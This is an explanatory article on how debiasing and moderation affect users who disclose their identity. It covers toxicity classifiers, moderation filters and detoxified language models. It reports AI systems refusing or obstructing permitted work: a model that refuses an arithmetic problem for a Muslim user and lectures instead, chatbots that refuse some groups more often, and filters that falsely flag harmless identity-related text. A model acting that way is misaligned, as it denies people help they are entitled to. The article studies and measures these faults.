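# Debiasing that penalizes users who disclose their identity

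## Two ways a debiased model can treat people unequally

Debiasing means changing an AI model so that it stops treating some groups of people worse than others. A developer might rebalance the training data, alter the training process, rewrite the model's instructions, or filter its inputs and outputs. Any such change, made to reduce bias or harm, is called a mitigation. The usual test of a mitigation compares groups with each other, such as Muslims with Christians or women with men. A model can do well on that test and still serve everyone who mentions a religion or a gender worse than it serves people who mention nothing about themselves.

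A tenant might write to a chatbot: "My landlord has kept my deposit and won't say why. How do I get it back?" The tenant could send only that, or first add "I'm a teacher," "I'm Christian" or "I'm Muslim." The legal problem is the same in all four messages, so the answers should be about equally good. Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used this design in *CompAIssionate Other*, with posts by people in distress. They put "I'm [identity]." in front of an otherwise unchanged post, using nine marginalized identities, four majority ones, "student" and "teacher," and included a version with nothing added.

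A disclosure is a user's statement of a personal attribute, such as "I'm Muslim." In the no-disclosure condition, the user makes the request without such a statement. A neutral disclosure, such as "I'm a teacher," is personal but names no demographic group, and it serves as a control.

### The group gap and the disclosure gap

Suppose raters score the quality of each answer from 0 to 100. The Christian's answer scores *a*, the Muslim's scores *b*, and the answer to the same request with no identity disclosed scores *n*. The group gap, *a* − *b*, is the difference in outcome between users who disclose different identities. The disclosure gap, (*a* + *b*)/2 − *n*, is the average outcome for users who disclose an identity minus the outcome when no identity is disclosed.

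The scores below are hypothetical. They show one model before any mitigation and after three different ones.

| Message begins | Before | Mitigation A | Mitigation B | Mitigation C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no disclosure) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| "I'm a teacher" | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| "I'm Christian" | 78 | 66 | 72 | 78 |
| "I'm Muslim" | 66 | 66 | 72 | 78 |
| **Group gap** | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Disclosure gap** | −8 | −14 | −8 | −2 |

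All three mitigations bring the group gap to zero, and a developer who looked only at that row would call all three a success. Mitigation A did this by giving Christians the poor answers that Muslims already had, which widened the disclosure gap. B moved both scores to their midpoint, which left the disclosure gap unchanged. C raised the Muslim's score to 78, where the Christian and the teacher already were. A mitigation can also create a disclosure gap where none existed. If the Christian had started at 86 and the Muslim at 74, their average would have matched the score for the bare request, and lowering the Christian's score to 74 would have opened a gap of −6. Training for equality between groups doesn't control the disclosure gap because the group gap, *a* − *b*, doesn't include the score *n*.

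(A negative gap is bad news when high scores are good. For refusals or flags the sign turns round.)

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for equality that comes from making people worse off. Mitigation A is a case of it. Ordinary levelling down may leave everyone in the same lowered position, but under mitigation A, users who say nothing about themselves keep the old quality of service.

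The difference between the two gaps matters in practice because any score that only compares identities with one another will miss a loss they all share equally. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2024) tested language models on general knowledge, arithmetic and programming after telling them that the user had one of 31 identities. Its summary score for bias is the standard deviation of performance across those identities. Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, lost a significant amount of accuracy whichever identity the user had. If the loss had been exactly the same for every identity, the standard deviation would have been zero. The researchers noticed the drop because their charts also showed performance with no identity given.

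Part of a disclosure gap may come from users saying anything personal at all, and the neutral disclosure measures that part. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) a set of tasks under three conditions. The agents received no biography of the user, a bland biography of a project coordinator who reads, watches films and sometimes travels, or the same biography followed by "I have a mental health condition." On harmless tasks, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 62.3% to 55.7% to 51.9%. The bland biography accounted for 6.6 of the 10.4 points lost, so comparing only the first and last conditions would overstate the effect of the mental-health disclosure. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 8.8 points with the bland biography and another 6.1 with the disclosure, while GPT-5 mini's score barely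 changed. The added effect of the disclosure was modest overall and not always statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Neutral disclosures are also much more common. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) covers 1,242,109 user messages, of which 428,865 revealed something personal. Job and education made up 25.1% of those, gender 0.3% and sexual orientation 0.1%. Few messages therefore contain explicit demographic disclosures, but these may matter more than one would expect from the percentages, because a chatbot with a memory can carry a single disclosure into later conversations.

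### Classifiers, post-training and reward models

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text for rudeness, abuse or hate. Developers train it on comments that people have labelled. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, used 160,000 Wikipedia comments, where "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make a reader likely to leave the discussion. A website picks a threshold and hides text that scores above it or sends it to a moderator. Harmless text that scores above the threshold is a false positive. The method will remain in use after the best-known classifier of this kind, Google's Perspective API, shuts down. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day.

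In pretraining, a chatbot learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and avoid harm. The developer typically trains the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives scores for them and shifts towards the kind that score well.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) compares chatbots' answers to users with different first names. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered the question "What is 44:4" with a ratio of adults to infants when the user's name was Melissa, and with chromosomes and genetic algorithms when it was Anthony. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Across a set of models and tasks, biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement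 learning. This is good evidence that post-training can shrink differences between the groups that first names suggest. But comparing Melissa with Anthony doesn't show how the model treats either of them compared with a user who has no name on file.

The scores in reinforcement learning usually come from a reward model, because people cannot grade answers by the million. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe the standard recipe. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a model to give each answer a single number, *r*, such that the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected one *y*⁻, the training minimizes

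−log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻) ),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The wider the margin in favour of the preferred answer, the smaller the loss.

That formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that adding any constant to every score under a single prompt therefore doesn't change the loss. So the score of an answer to "I'm Muslim. My landlord has kept my deposit" may not be on the same scale as the score of an answer to the request without the disclosure. Someone who subtracts one from the other to find a disclosure gap might be measuring only a shift in the scale.

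Much of the work on bias relies on counterfactual pairs, two inputs that are the same except for the identity stated. Garg and colleagues made theirs by swapping words, such as "gay" for "straight". Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. Both inputs in such a pair name an identity, so researchers have to add a third input if they want to test one that names none.

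### Three places for an identity term

An identity term is a word that names a demographic group, whoever it refers to. It can appear in text a model judges, in an answer a model writes, or in what users say about themselves.

Toxicity classifiers can score text differently because of the identity terms in it. Garg and colleagues report a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability. Neither sentence reveals anything about its writer. Identity terms in a model's answer can also affect the score it gets from a reward model. Christian and colleagues found that some reward models give low scores to answers that mention groups such as Jews or Black people. The person who asked may belong to any group and may not have said which.

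When users disclose their own identity, a different issue arises, which Eloundou and colleagues call first-person fairness, or fairness towards the person in the conversation. They contrast it with third-person fairness, which is fairness towards people whom a system ranks, such as job applicants. They note that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

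Vijjini and colleagues noticed that models sometimes took the user's identity for their own, and answered a disabled user with "As a physically disabled person, I cannot answer…". This mix-up occurred in 76.9% of their checks when the model's standing instructions consisted only of "I am" and the identity, and in none when "You are a helpful assistant" came first. If researchers studying disclosure don't check for this mix-up, a drop in accuracy that they attribute to the user's identity could come from the model playing a role.

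The three places overlap. When someone writes "I'm a gay man" on a forum that runs a classifier, the post is both a disclosure and text that the classifier judges. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, cite a study of commercial moderation systems that were disproportionately likely to flag posts in which people shared experiences of racism. A classifier could also mark identity terms as toxic, a developer could use it to filter training text, and the resulting chatbot could then handle Muslim users badly. Each step would need its own evidence, because a false positive on a forum comment doesn't establish that a chatbot gives worse advice.

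### What counts as a penalty

A penalty is a loss that users suffer because they disclosed an identity, measured against the no-disclosure condition. The tenant might get a plain refusal, a wrong deadline for going to court, or a flag on the message. The answer might also open with a lecture on respect between faiths, assume that the landlord is prejudiced when the tenant never suggested it, or leave out the small-claims procedure that everyone else is told about.

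Researchers have observed most of these in some form. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) reports that ChatGPT's refusal rates varied with the age, gender and ethnicity that simulated users declared, and that it refused women more often than men when they asked for censored information. This is a gap between groups, and we would need the refusal rate for users who disclosed nothing to tell whether disclosure made refusals more likely for either group. Vijjini and colleagues show a model that solved a school arithmetic problem about the profit on a renovated house. With a Muslim user, the model objected that flipping houses was illegal and unethical, a response that combined a refusal, a wrong answer and a lecture.

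An unsupported assumption is harder to spot because it can sound kind. One person in the study by Goel and colleagues was recovering from surgery and worried about the rent. When "I'm White" was added to the start of the post, the answer mentioned the stress of "financial worries". When "I'm an immigrant" was added instead, nearly the same sentence had "your immigration status" in place of "financial worries", though the rest of the post didn't mention immigration.

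Advice can shift in ways that users disagree about. Wohn and colleagues collected 345,000 answers from six models to questions of the form "Should I do A or B?", with and without a statement that the user was autistic. After the disclosure, the models more often recommended skipping social events, avoiding confrontation and staying away from romance. The researchers also interviewed 11 autistic people, some of whom found such advice affirming and others infantilizing. It is not obvious how a single quality score should reflect this disagreement.

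Some answers should depend on a person's identity. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, collected thousands of questions on which equal treatment is wrong. For example, the US military draft applies only to men. A shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but has to consider accommodating a hijab. A person's religion can determine whether an asylum claim is plausible. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) also warns that forcing a model to treat groups identically can lead to serious factual errors. Identity can matter when a model classifies text, too. Garg and colleagues give the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, so a classifier has good reason to score them differently.

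A difference between two answers therefore doesn't prove harm. Demir and colleagues label each of their pairs to show whether the demographic detail affects what a correct answer must contain. Another way to handle this is to score each answer against what would be right for that user. By that standard, identical answers can still fail one of the users. If a woman says she wears a hijab and gets the same paragraph on shop dress codes as the man with the baseball cap, the group gap in wording is zero, but her answer omits the one piece of law she needed.

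To test directly whether a mitigation aimed at the group gap creates, preserves or widens a disclosure gap, researchers need scores with and without disclosure, both before and after the mitigation. Each score needs an error margin because chatbots' responses vary from one try to the next. Audits of finished models, such as Yildirim's or that of Wohn and colleagues, provide only the scores from after the mitigation. They can show that people who disclose something get different or worse service, but the cause might be a mitigation or stereotypes in the pretraining text that no mitigation reached.

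## Toxicity classifiers that flag identity words

Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, noticed that its early toxicity models gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man." *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the fault to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors talk to each other. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. For "homosexual" the figures were 0.8% and 0.2%, and for "Muslim" 0.2% and 0.1%. "Heterosexual" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than elsewhere.

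About one comment in ten was toxic, so these percentages imply that more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A model that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would have been right more often than wrong. Only a few hundred harmless comments contained the word, too few for the model to learn to tell insults from harmless uses.

### Adding harmless text

For Jigsaw's first remedy, Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and looked for those that appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments. They then added 4,620 harmless passages containing those terms to the training data, enough to bring the toxic share of text containing each term down to the average. They balanced short and long texts separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and the model was sensitive to length. The passages came from Wikipedia articles, which saved the cost of labelling them.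 The researchers checked 1,000 and found 99.5% harmless. Garg and colleagues later used a more complex method that directly penalized differences in score between identities.

They trained the same neural network ten times on the original comments, ten times with the chosen passages added, and ten times with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead. They included the random passages to check whether any extra text would have helped.

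To test the models, the researchers filled templates with identity terms from "queer" to "Canadian". Some templates were harmless, such as "I am [identity]," and others were toxic, such as "I hate all [identity]." This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then added up the absolute differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The sum fell by 29% with the chosen passages and rose by 5% with the random ones. A similar sum for missed abuse fell by 16%. On ordinary comments the model separated toxic from harmless about as well as before.

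So the remedy worked, though far from completely. But every sentence in the template test contains an identity term, so the sum would not reflect a false positive rate that was equally high for all the terms.

Dixon and colleagues also point out that a biased score doesn't always hurt the person who wrote the comment. If a website deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, people who write "gay" lose their comments. If moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, those comments may be published first.

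### Comparing the first and sixth Perspective models

A false positive rate depends on the threshold, and each website picks its own. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed measures that depend only on how a classifier ranks comments. The measures are based on a standard metric, AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means the classifier ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

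Comments that mention a particular group are the subgroup, and all others are the background. "Positive" means toxic and "negative" means harmless.

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments within the subgroup.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless subgroup comments. A low value points to false positives for the subgroup.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic subgroup comments. A low value points to missed abuse.

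Here are invented scores for eight comments.

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that mention gay people | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| Other comments | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.80 |

Among the comments that mention gay people, both toxic ones score above both harmless ones, so subgroup AUC is 1. BNSP AUC is also 1, because 0.90 and 0.95 are above 0.10 and 0.20. BPSN AUC compares 0.60 and 0.80 with 0.50 and 0.70. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, but the toxic comment at 0.60 ranks below the harmless one at 0.70, so the value is 0.75. A website with a threshold of 0.55 would catch all the toxic comments but also remove the harmless one at 0.70. If it raised the threshold to 0.75 to keep that comment, it would miss the toxic one at 0.60.

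Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had built with the remedy of adding harmless text. They also used the average equality gap to compare harmless sentences that contain a term with harmless sentences that don't. The gap runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and adding 0.5 gives the probability that a sentence with the term scores higher than one without it. The last two columns below show this probability. All the sentences come from templates like those of Dixon and colleagues.

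| Term | BPSN AUC, first model | BPSN AUC, sixth model | Outscores other harmless text, first model | Outscores other harmless text, sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 100% | 95% |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 97% | 91% |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 91% | 82% |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 76% | 82% |

The first model usually scored a harmless sentence with "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence about somebody else. The sixth model largely corrected this, but it still scored a harmless sentence with "gay" above other harmless sentences 97% of the time. This would matter on a website that shows the lowest-scoring comments first, but it may not matter on one with a high threshold, because both sentences would stay below it.

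The researchers then collected 1.8 million real comments from online forums and had people mark which groups were mentioned in 450,000 of them. This also caught phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of terms would miss. Among comments shorter than 100 characters, the sixth model did better for most groups, but not for Black and Asian people, whose identity terms had received no additional harmless text. When the researchers included longer comments, the two models differed much less. The mitigation therefore helped mainly where Jigsaw had added harmless text, most of which was short.

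Perspective API is in its last month of service. According to its closing notice, it is shutting down because demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen now that AI capabilities have evolved, and customers will get no direct help moving to a replacement.

### Filters on generative AI

Developers now put similar classifiers between a chatbot and its users to block harmful text before anyone sees it. They have also used these classifiers to train language models, where errors can spread further. A filter is itself a mitigation, and its baseline is unusually clear because nothing is blocked without it. If the filter wrongly blocks text that mentions an identity more often than text that doesn't, it creates a new inequality.

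Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five systems: Perspective, Google Cloud's moderation service, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Meta's Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. They ran 543,859 online comments and similar short texts through each system, along with 23,722 texts closer to what people ask generative AI to write, mostly film plots and television synopses. They used age ratings as labels for this second set, so flagging the plot of a film rated PG-13 or milder counted as an error.

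For each of nine identity groups, the researchers divided the false positive rate for texts about that group by the overall rate. Claude wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless texts in the generative AI set but about 25% of those about men, a ratio of 3. OpenAI's overall rate was 3%, and its ratio for men was 5. Perspective came closest to treating the groups equally, and its highest ratio was 1.58, for short texts about LGBT people. The researchers attribute this to the long attention that its developer, Jigsaw, has given the problem. Perspective's ratios use median scores instead of flags, so they are only loosely comparable with those for Claude and OpenAI.

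Proebsting and colleagues come closer to comparing texts about a group with texts about no group, which a ratio to the overall rate doesn't do. Their regression on harmless texts estimates how much each identity adds to the chance of a false flag when the text's other identities, its length, the type of dataset and the presence of slurs stay the same. The figures below are their results converted into odds ratios. A value of 2 means that the odds of a false flag double when a text is about that group.

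| Text is about | Llama Guard | Claude | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Christian religion | 5.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| White people | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Non-white people | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Women | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| LGBT people | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Men | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Straight people | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Disabled people | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Christians | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Texts about men and texts about women both do worse than texts about neither, and the same is true of texts about white and non-white people. An audit of OpenAI's filter that compared only texts about men with texts about women would have missed most of the loss.

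Some of these differences may come from the rest of the text. Films about men may contain more shootings, and many of the false flags in the generative AI set were for violent plots. Proebsting and colleagues accept that they can't attribute all of the effect to identity, so they also ran the template sentences of Dixon and colleagues, in which only the identity term varies. OpenAI had trained its filter on sentences of this kind, and its ratio was at or near zero for seven of the nine groups, but 3.6 for LGBT terms and 1.8 for "straight" terms. The mitigation seems to have worked for most groups but failed for sexual orientation.

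The filters also made different kinds of mistakes about different groups, which a single toxicity score would not have shown. They tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm, texts about non-Christian religions as hate, and texts about both gay and straight people as sexual.

### Slurs that a community has reclaimed

A reclaimed slur is an abusive word that members of the group it targets now use to express friendship or pride. Writers who use one can reveal their identity without stating it, but a classifier given only the text cannot reliably determine whether they belong to the group.

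In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the "f-word" for gay men and the "b-word" for women. They asked 21 annotators from the targeted communities whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, first assuming that the post's author belonged to the targeted group, then assuming that the author did not. They compared the share of annotators who answered yes with Perspective's identity attack score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

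For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's score was off by 0.42 on average if the author was assumed to be Black, and so from the group that has reclaimed the word, but by only 0.14 if not. No post with the word scored below 0.40. For the other two slurs, the assumed author made little difference to the error. One of Perspective's largest errors was on a remark in British slang about smoking 20 cigarettes at once.

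The annotators also often disagreed with each other. Agreement was no higher than 0.33 on any question, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The researchers recruited through networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, so the answers don't represent whole communities, but the answers do make it doubtful that there is one correct label for a model to learn.

The language models that Chance and Chang (2026) tested on the same 300 posts in *Policy Over Purpose* haven't solved the problem. They included four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard) and four general models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with Perspective as a baseline. All are well behind the current frontier. Agreement with the annotators' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is again chance, and was almost always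 negative for the n-word.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. Its developers designed it to judge requests to a chatbot, so ordinary posts were an unfair test, but a platform that used it to moderate posts would remove every reclaimed use. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way, so labelling every post "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt.

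### Abuse that gets through

Comments about certain groups are more often abusive, as a defender of these systems could point out. In the forum comments that Borkan and colleagues studied, 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality were toxic, against 8% of all comments. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, a student project that used comments from the same source, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) found that 14.9% of comments that mentioned any identity were toxic, against 6.8% of the rest.

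This explains why a good classifier would flag more comments about gay people in total, but it doesn't justify a higher false positive rate, which is measured only on harmless comments. A classifier that gives "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score penalizes the writer for other people's insults containing the word "gay".

The more serious worry is that cutting false positives lets more abuse through, as raising the threshold did in the example with eight comments. This depends on how the developer cuts them. Perspective's sixth model ranked comments better than the first, and better ranking can reduce both kinds of error. The lowest BNSP AUC among the 20 terms with the worst results on the templates rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so abuse that named a group became slightly easier to tell from harmless text. However, the templates are very simple sentences, and real insults are harder to detect.

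Chance and Chang describe a cruder fix. They added a line to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model had mostly become more lenient, so it got more of the reclaimed posts right but was more likely to miss real abuse.

Rebalancing can also increase false positives. Reichert and colleagues retrained several classifiers on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, with and without identity terms. In their simplest model, the false positive rate rose from 3% to 10% for comments that mentioned an identity and from 1% to 6% for other comments, though the model missed less abuse of both kinds. The ratio between the two false positive rates fell from 3 to 1.7, but the difference grew from 2 percentage points to 4, so reporting only the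 ratio would hide the wider gap. Half of the new training data was toxic, against 8% of the original, which probably made the model more likely to flag any comment.

A filter can also avoid false positives by flagging almost nothing. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran 258 counselling transcripts through three filters and compared the results with human labels. OpenAI's filter flagged only 2% and ShieldGemma 1%, and they caught 9% and 3% of the harmful responses from therapists. Llama Guard flagged 28% and caught 34%, but about nine in ten of its flags were for "specialized advice", a category that covers much of what a therapist normally says. When the researchers gave harmful and harmless cases equal weight, all three filters were 51% to 53% accurate, barely better than chance. The researchers didn't vary the clients' identities, so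 the study doesn't show whether a gay client's session is more likely to be flagged than anyone else's.

Filters also differ in what they classify as hate. *Model-Dependent Moderation*, by Fasching and Lelkes, compared seven systems, including Perspective, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that the classification of the same text depended heavily on the system used. According to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, results were more consistent for statements on race, gender and sexual orientation than for statements on class or education, and they varied widely for statements about Christians. A website that replaces Perspective this month may therefore change which groups its users can mention without being flagged, even if its written rules stay the same.

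## Language models trained away from toxic text

Researchers have also used toxicity classifiers, and the labelled comments used to train them, to make language models less abusive, a process called detoxification. Mistakes in the classifier or the labels can then carry over into the language model.

### How the mistakes get in

Suppose a toxicity classifier gives high scores to harmless sentences containing "gay" because the word appeared so often in the insults in its training data. If a developer uses the classifier to discard every pretraining document that scores above a threshold, harmless documents containing "gay" will be removed at a higher rate than other harmless documents. A language model learns how likely each word is from the remaining text, which contains fewer ordinary uses of "gay", so it gives those uses lower probabilities.

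Perspective's remaining bias against harmless sentences with "gay" may not matter on a website that acts only on high scores, but it can matter when a developer filters training text at low ones. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, discarded documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or even 0.05, although they consider thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9 advisable for moderating comments. They note that Perspective's own work to reduce bias concentrates on the higher scores.

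A developer can also continue training a finished model on text that people have rated harmless. The new training overwrites part of what the model learned earlier, which the developer hopes will include the abuse. If the raters wrongly marked comments about gay people as toxic, the new text will lack those comments, and the model may lose some of its ability to handle them, even if no classifier is used.

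Steering changes which words a language model chooses as it writes, without retraining it. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and steering lowers the probability of words that lead towards text a classifier would flag as toxic. After "My brother is", the chance of "gay" might fall from one in 100 to one in 1,000 while the chance of "tall" stays the same. A simpler method has the model write several continuations and keeps the one with the lowest toxicity score.

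### Detoxifying GPT-2

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues tried four detoxification methods on the medium-sized version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. They used online comments labeled for toxicity and left out those that divided the raters.

- DAPT continues GPT-2's training on the harmless comments.
- PPLM trains a small classifier on GPT-2's internal activity, then adjusts that activity before each word in whatever direction lowers the predicted toxicity.
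- GeDi combines GPT-2's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on harmless text.
- Output filtering generates ten continuations and returns the least toxic.

They measured the damage with perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

exp( −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁ … *xᵢ*₋₁) ),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Lower is better.

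Xu and colleagues tested the models on three sets of tweets. The first was in White-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans, and the second had versions of the same tweets in African-American English. The third had 1,000 tweets with minority identity terms such as "gay", "transgender", "Mexican" and "Muslim". The researchers used Perspective to separate toxic tweets from harmless ones, which probably excluded some of the harmless tweets that biased classifiers handle worst.

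Perplexity rose sharply on toxic tweets, as intended. It also rose on harmless tweets, and it rose more on those in African-American English or with identity terms than on those in White-aligned English. With PPLM, it grew by a factor of 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets with identity terms. The typical probability of the correct next token therefore fell to about half its earlier value for the first group and less than a quarter for the second. Part of the increase probably came from the shift from online comments to Twitter, but that shift affected all the tweets.

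This comes fairly close to comparing text that names an identity with text that doesn't. But the two sets contain different tweets, so their topics also differ. The word list also has no majority terms such as "straight" or "Christian", so the result could reflect a penalty on minorities or on mentioning any identity.

Stronger detoxification made the inequality worse with every method that changes the word probabilities. With GeDi's strength set to zero, which is plain GPT-2, perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-aligned English. At the strongest setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high. That figure is an extreme, and for their main comparison Xu and colleagues set GeDi to a hundredth of its default strength because the default produced nearly infinite perplexities.

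Output filtering doesn't alter the word probabilities, so the researchers left it out of the perplexity test but included it in the human evaluation. They gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each variety of English, and had them continue each one for 30 tokens. Crowdworkers then compared each detoxified continuation with one from plain GPT-2.

All four methods made the text less toxic but usually also worse. The loss in quality was greater for African-American English in fluency, style and especially staying on topic. When judging which text stayed on topic better, the crowdworkers preferred GeDi to plain GPT-2 only half as often for African-American prompts as for White-aligned ones. Given a tweet about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, GeDi continued the White-aligned version in ordinary English and the African-American version with "Mine uh unlimited number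 of vistors u". None of the prompts came from the tweets with identity terms, so perplexity is the only evidence for those tweets.

### The argument about hiding one's identity

Xu and colleagues argue that the harm goes beyond what a model writes. If a detoxified model also understands African-American English less well, speakers of the dialect will have to code-switch, rewriting their requests in White-aligned English to get good service. People may likewise avoid mentioning that they are gay or Muslim. Xu and colleagues call this a microaggression that may drive people away from the technology, and add that having one's identity silenced by a machine can lead to self-stigma and lasting harm to health. They give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could talk about Christianity but not Islam.

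The first step of the argument is well supported, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and the ratings confirm that the continuations got worse. The claim about users' behaviour is a prediction, because nobody in the experiment asked for help, disclosed anything or decided to keep quiet. Zo might well have given the same refusal to a Muslim who mentioned their faith, but the example is about a topic, and a system can avoid a topic while still serving people normally when they mention it in passing.

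### Filtering the text before training

Welbl and colleagues, then at DeepMind, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on C4, a large collection of web pages. They trained further copies on C4 after filtering it with Perspective. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents, 0.1 kept 57%, and 0.05 kept 22%.

Loss per token is the logarithm of perplexity. With the strictest filter, loss rose by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 0.9 on the most likely, so perplexity grew by factors of about 1.2 and 2.5. Loss rose for every group examined, though not equally. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about actresses. Among four ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and its loss rose the most. Loss also rose more for African-American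 English than for White-aligned English, which the model already predicted better.

The "unfiltered" model was also trained on filtered text. C4's creators had already removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of that removal.

Human raters found the filtered models' text less toxic, and about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as before. For prompts in African-American English, the average toxicity rating fell from 0.11 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the quality ratings are for general web prompts and aren't broken down by dialect, so they don't contradict the drop that Xu and colleagues found.

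A small change in loss can also accompany a severe bias. Suppose a filter on a model's output rejects nearly every text about actresses and lets through only a fraction ε of them. The probability of any such text falls to no less than ε times its old value. For a text of *n* tokens, this adds at most −(ln ε)/*n* to the loss per token. If the filter lets through only one such text in 100 million and the text has 500 tokens, the increase is less than 0.04. Welbl and colleagues, who proved this bound, conclude that a large gap in loss can demonstrate bias but a small one can't rule it out.

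### "Gay" in 30% of flagged text

In the paper's best-known results, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the passages that the unfiltered model generated, and in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. For the model trained with the strictest filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the passages above that score. Between the same two models, the share of these passages containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

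Strict filtering also made flagged passages much rarer, so the percentages don't show that the model wrote about gay people more or insulted them more. If filtering cut flagged passages from 1,000 to 100, for example, those with "gay" would fall from 41 to 30 and those without it from 959 to 70. The share with the word would grow sevenfold even though the number of such passages fell. The percentages also don't show how often the filtered model used the word overall.

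They do show that filtering removed other flagged text much faster than flagged text containing "gay". Perspective's mistakes are one likely reason. One member of the team read 50 flagged passages and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. The share of mistakes could be anywhere from a third to two thirds, depending on the unclear cases, and with only 50 passages, chance alone could move the 32% to roughly 21% or 46%. The judgments were also one person's opinion. The check shows that many of the flags were wrong, but it doesn't establish that most were.

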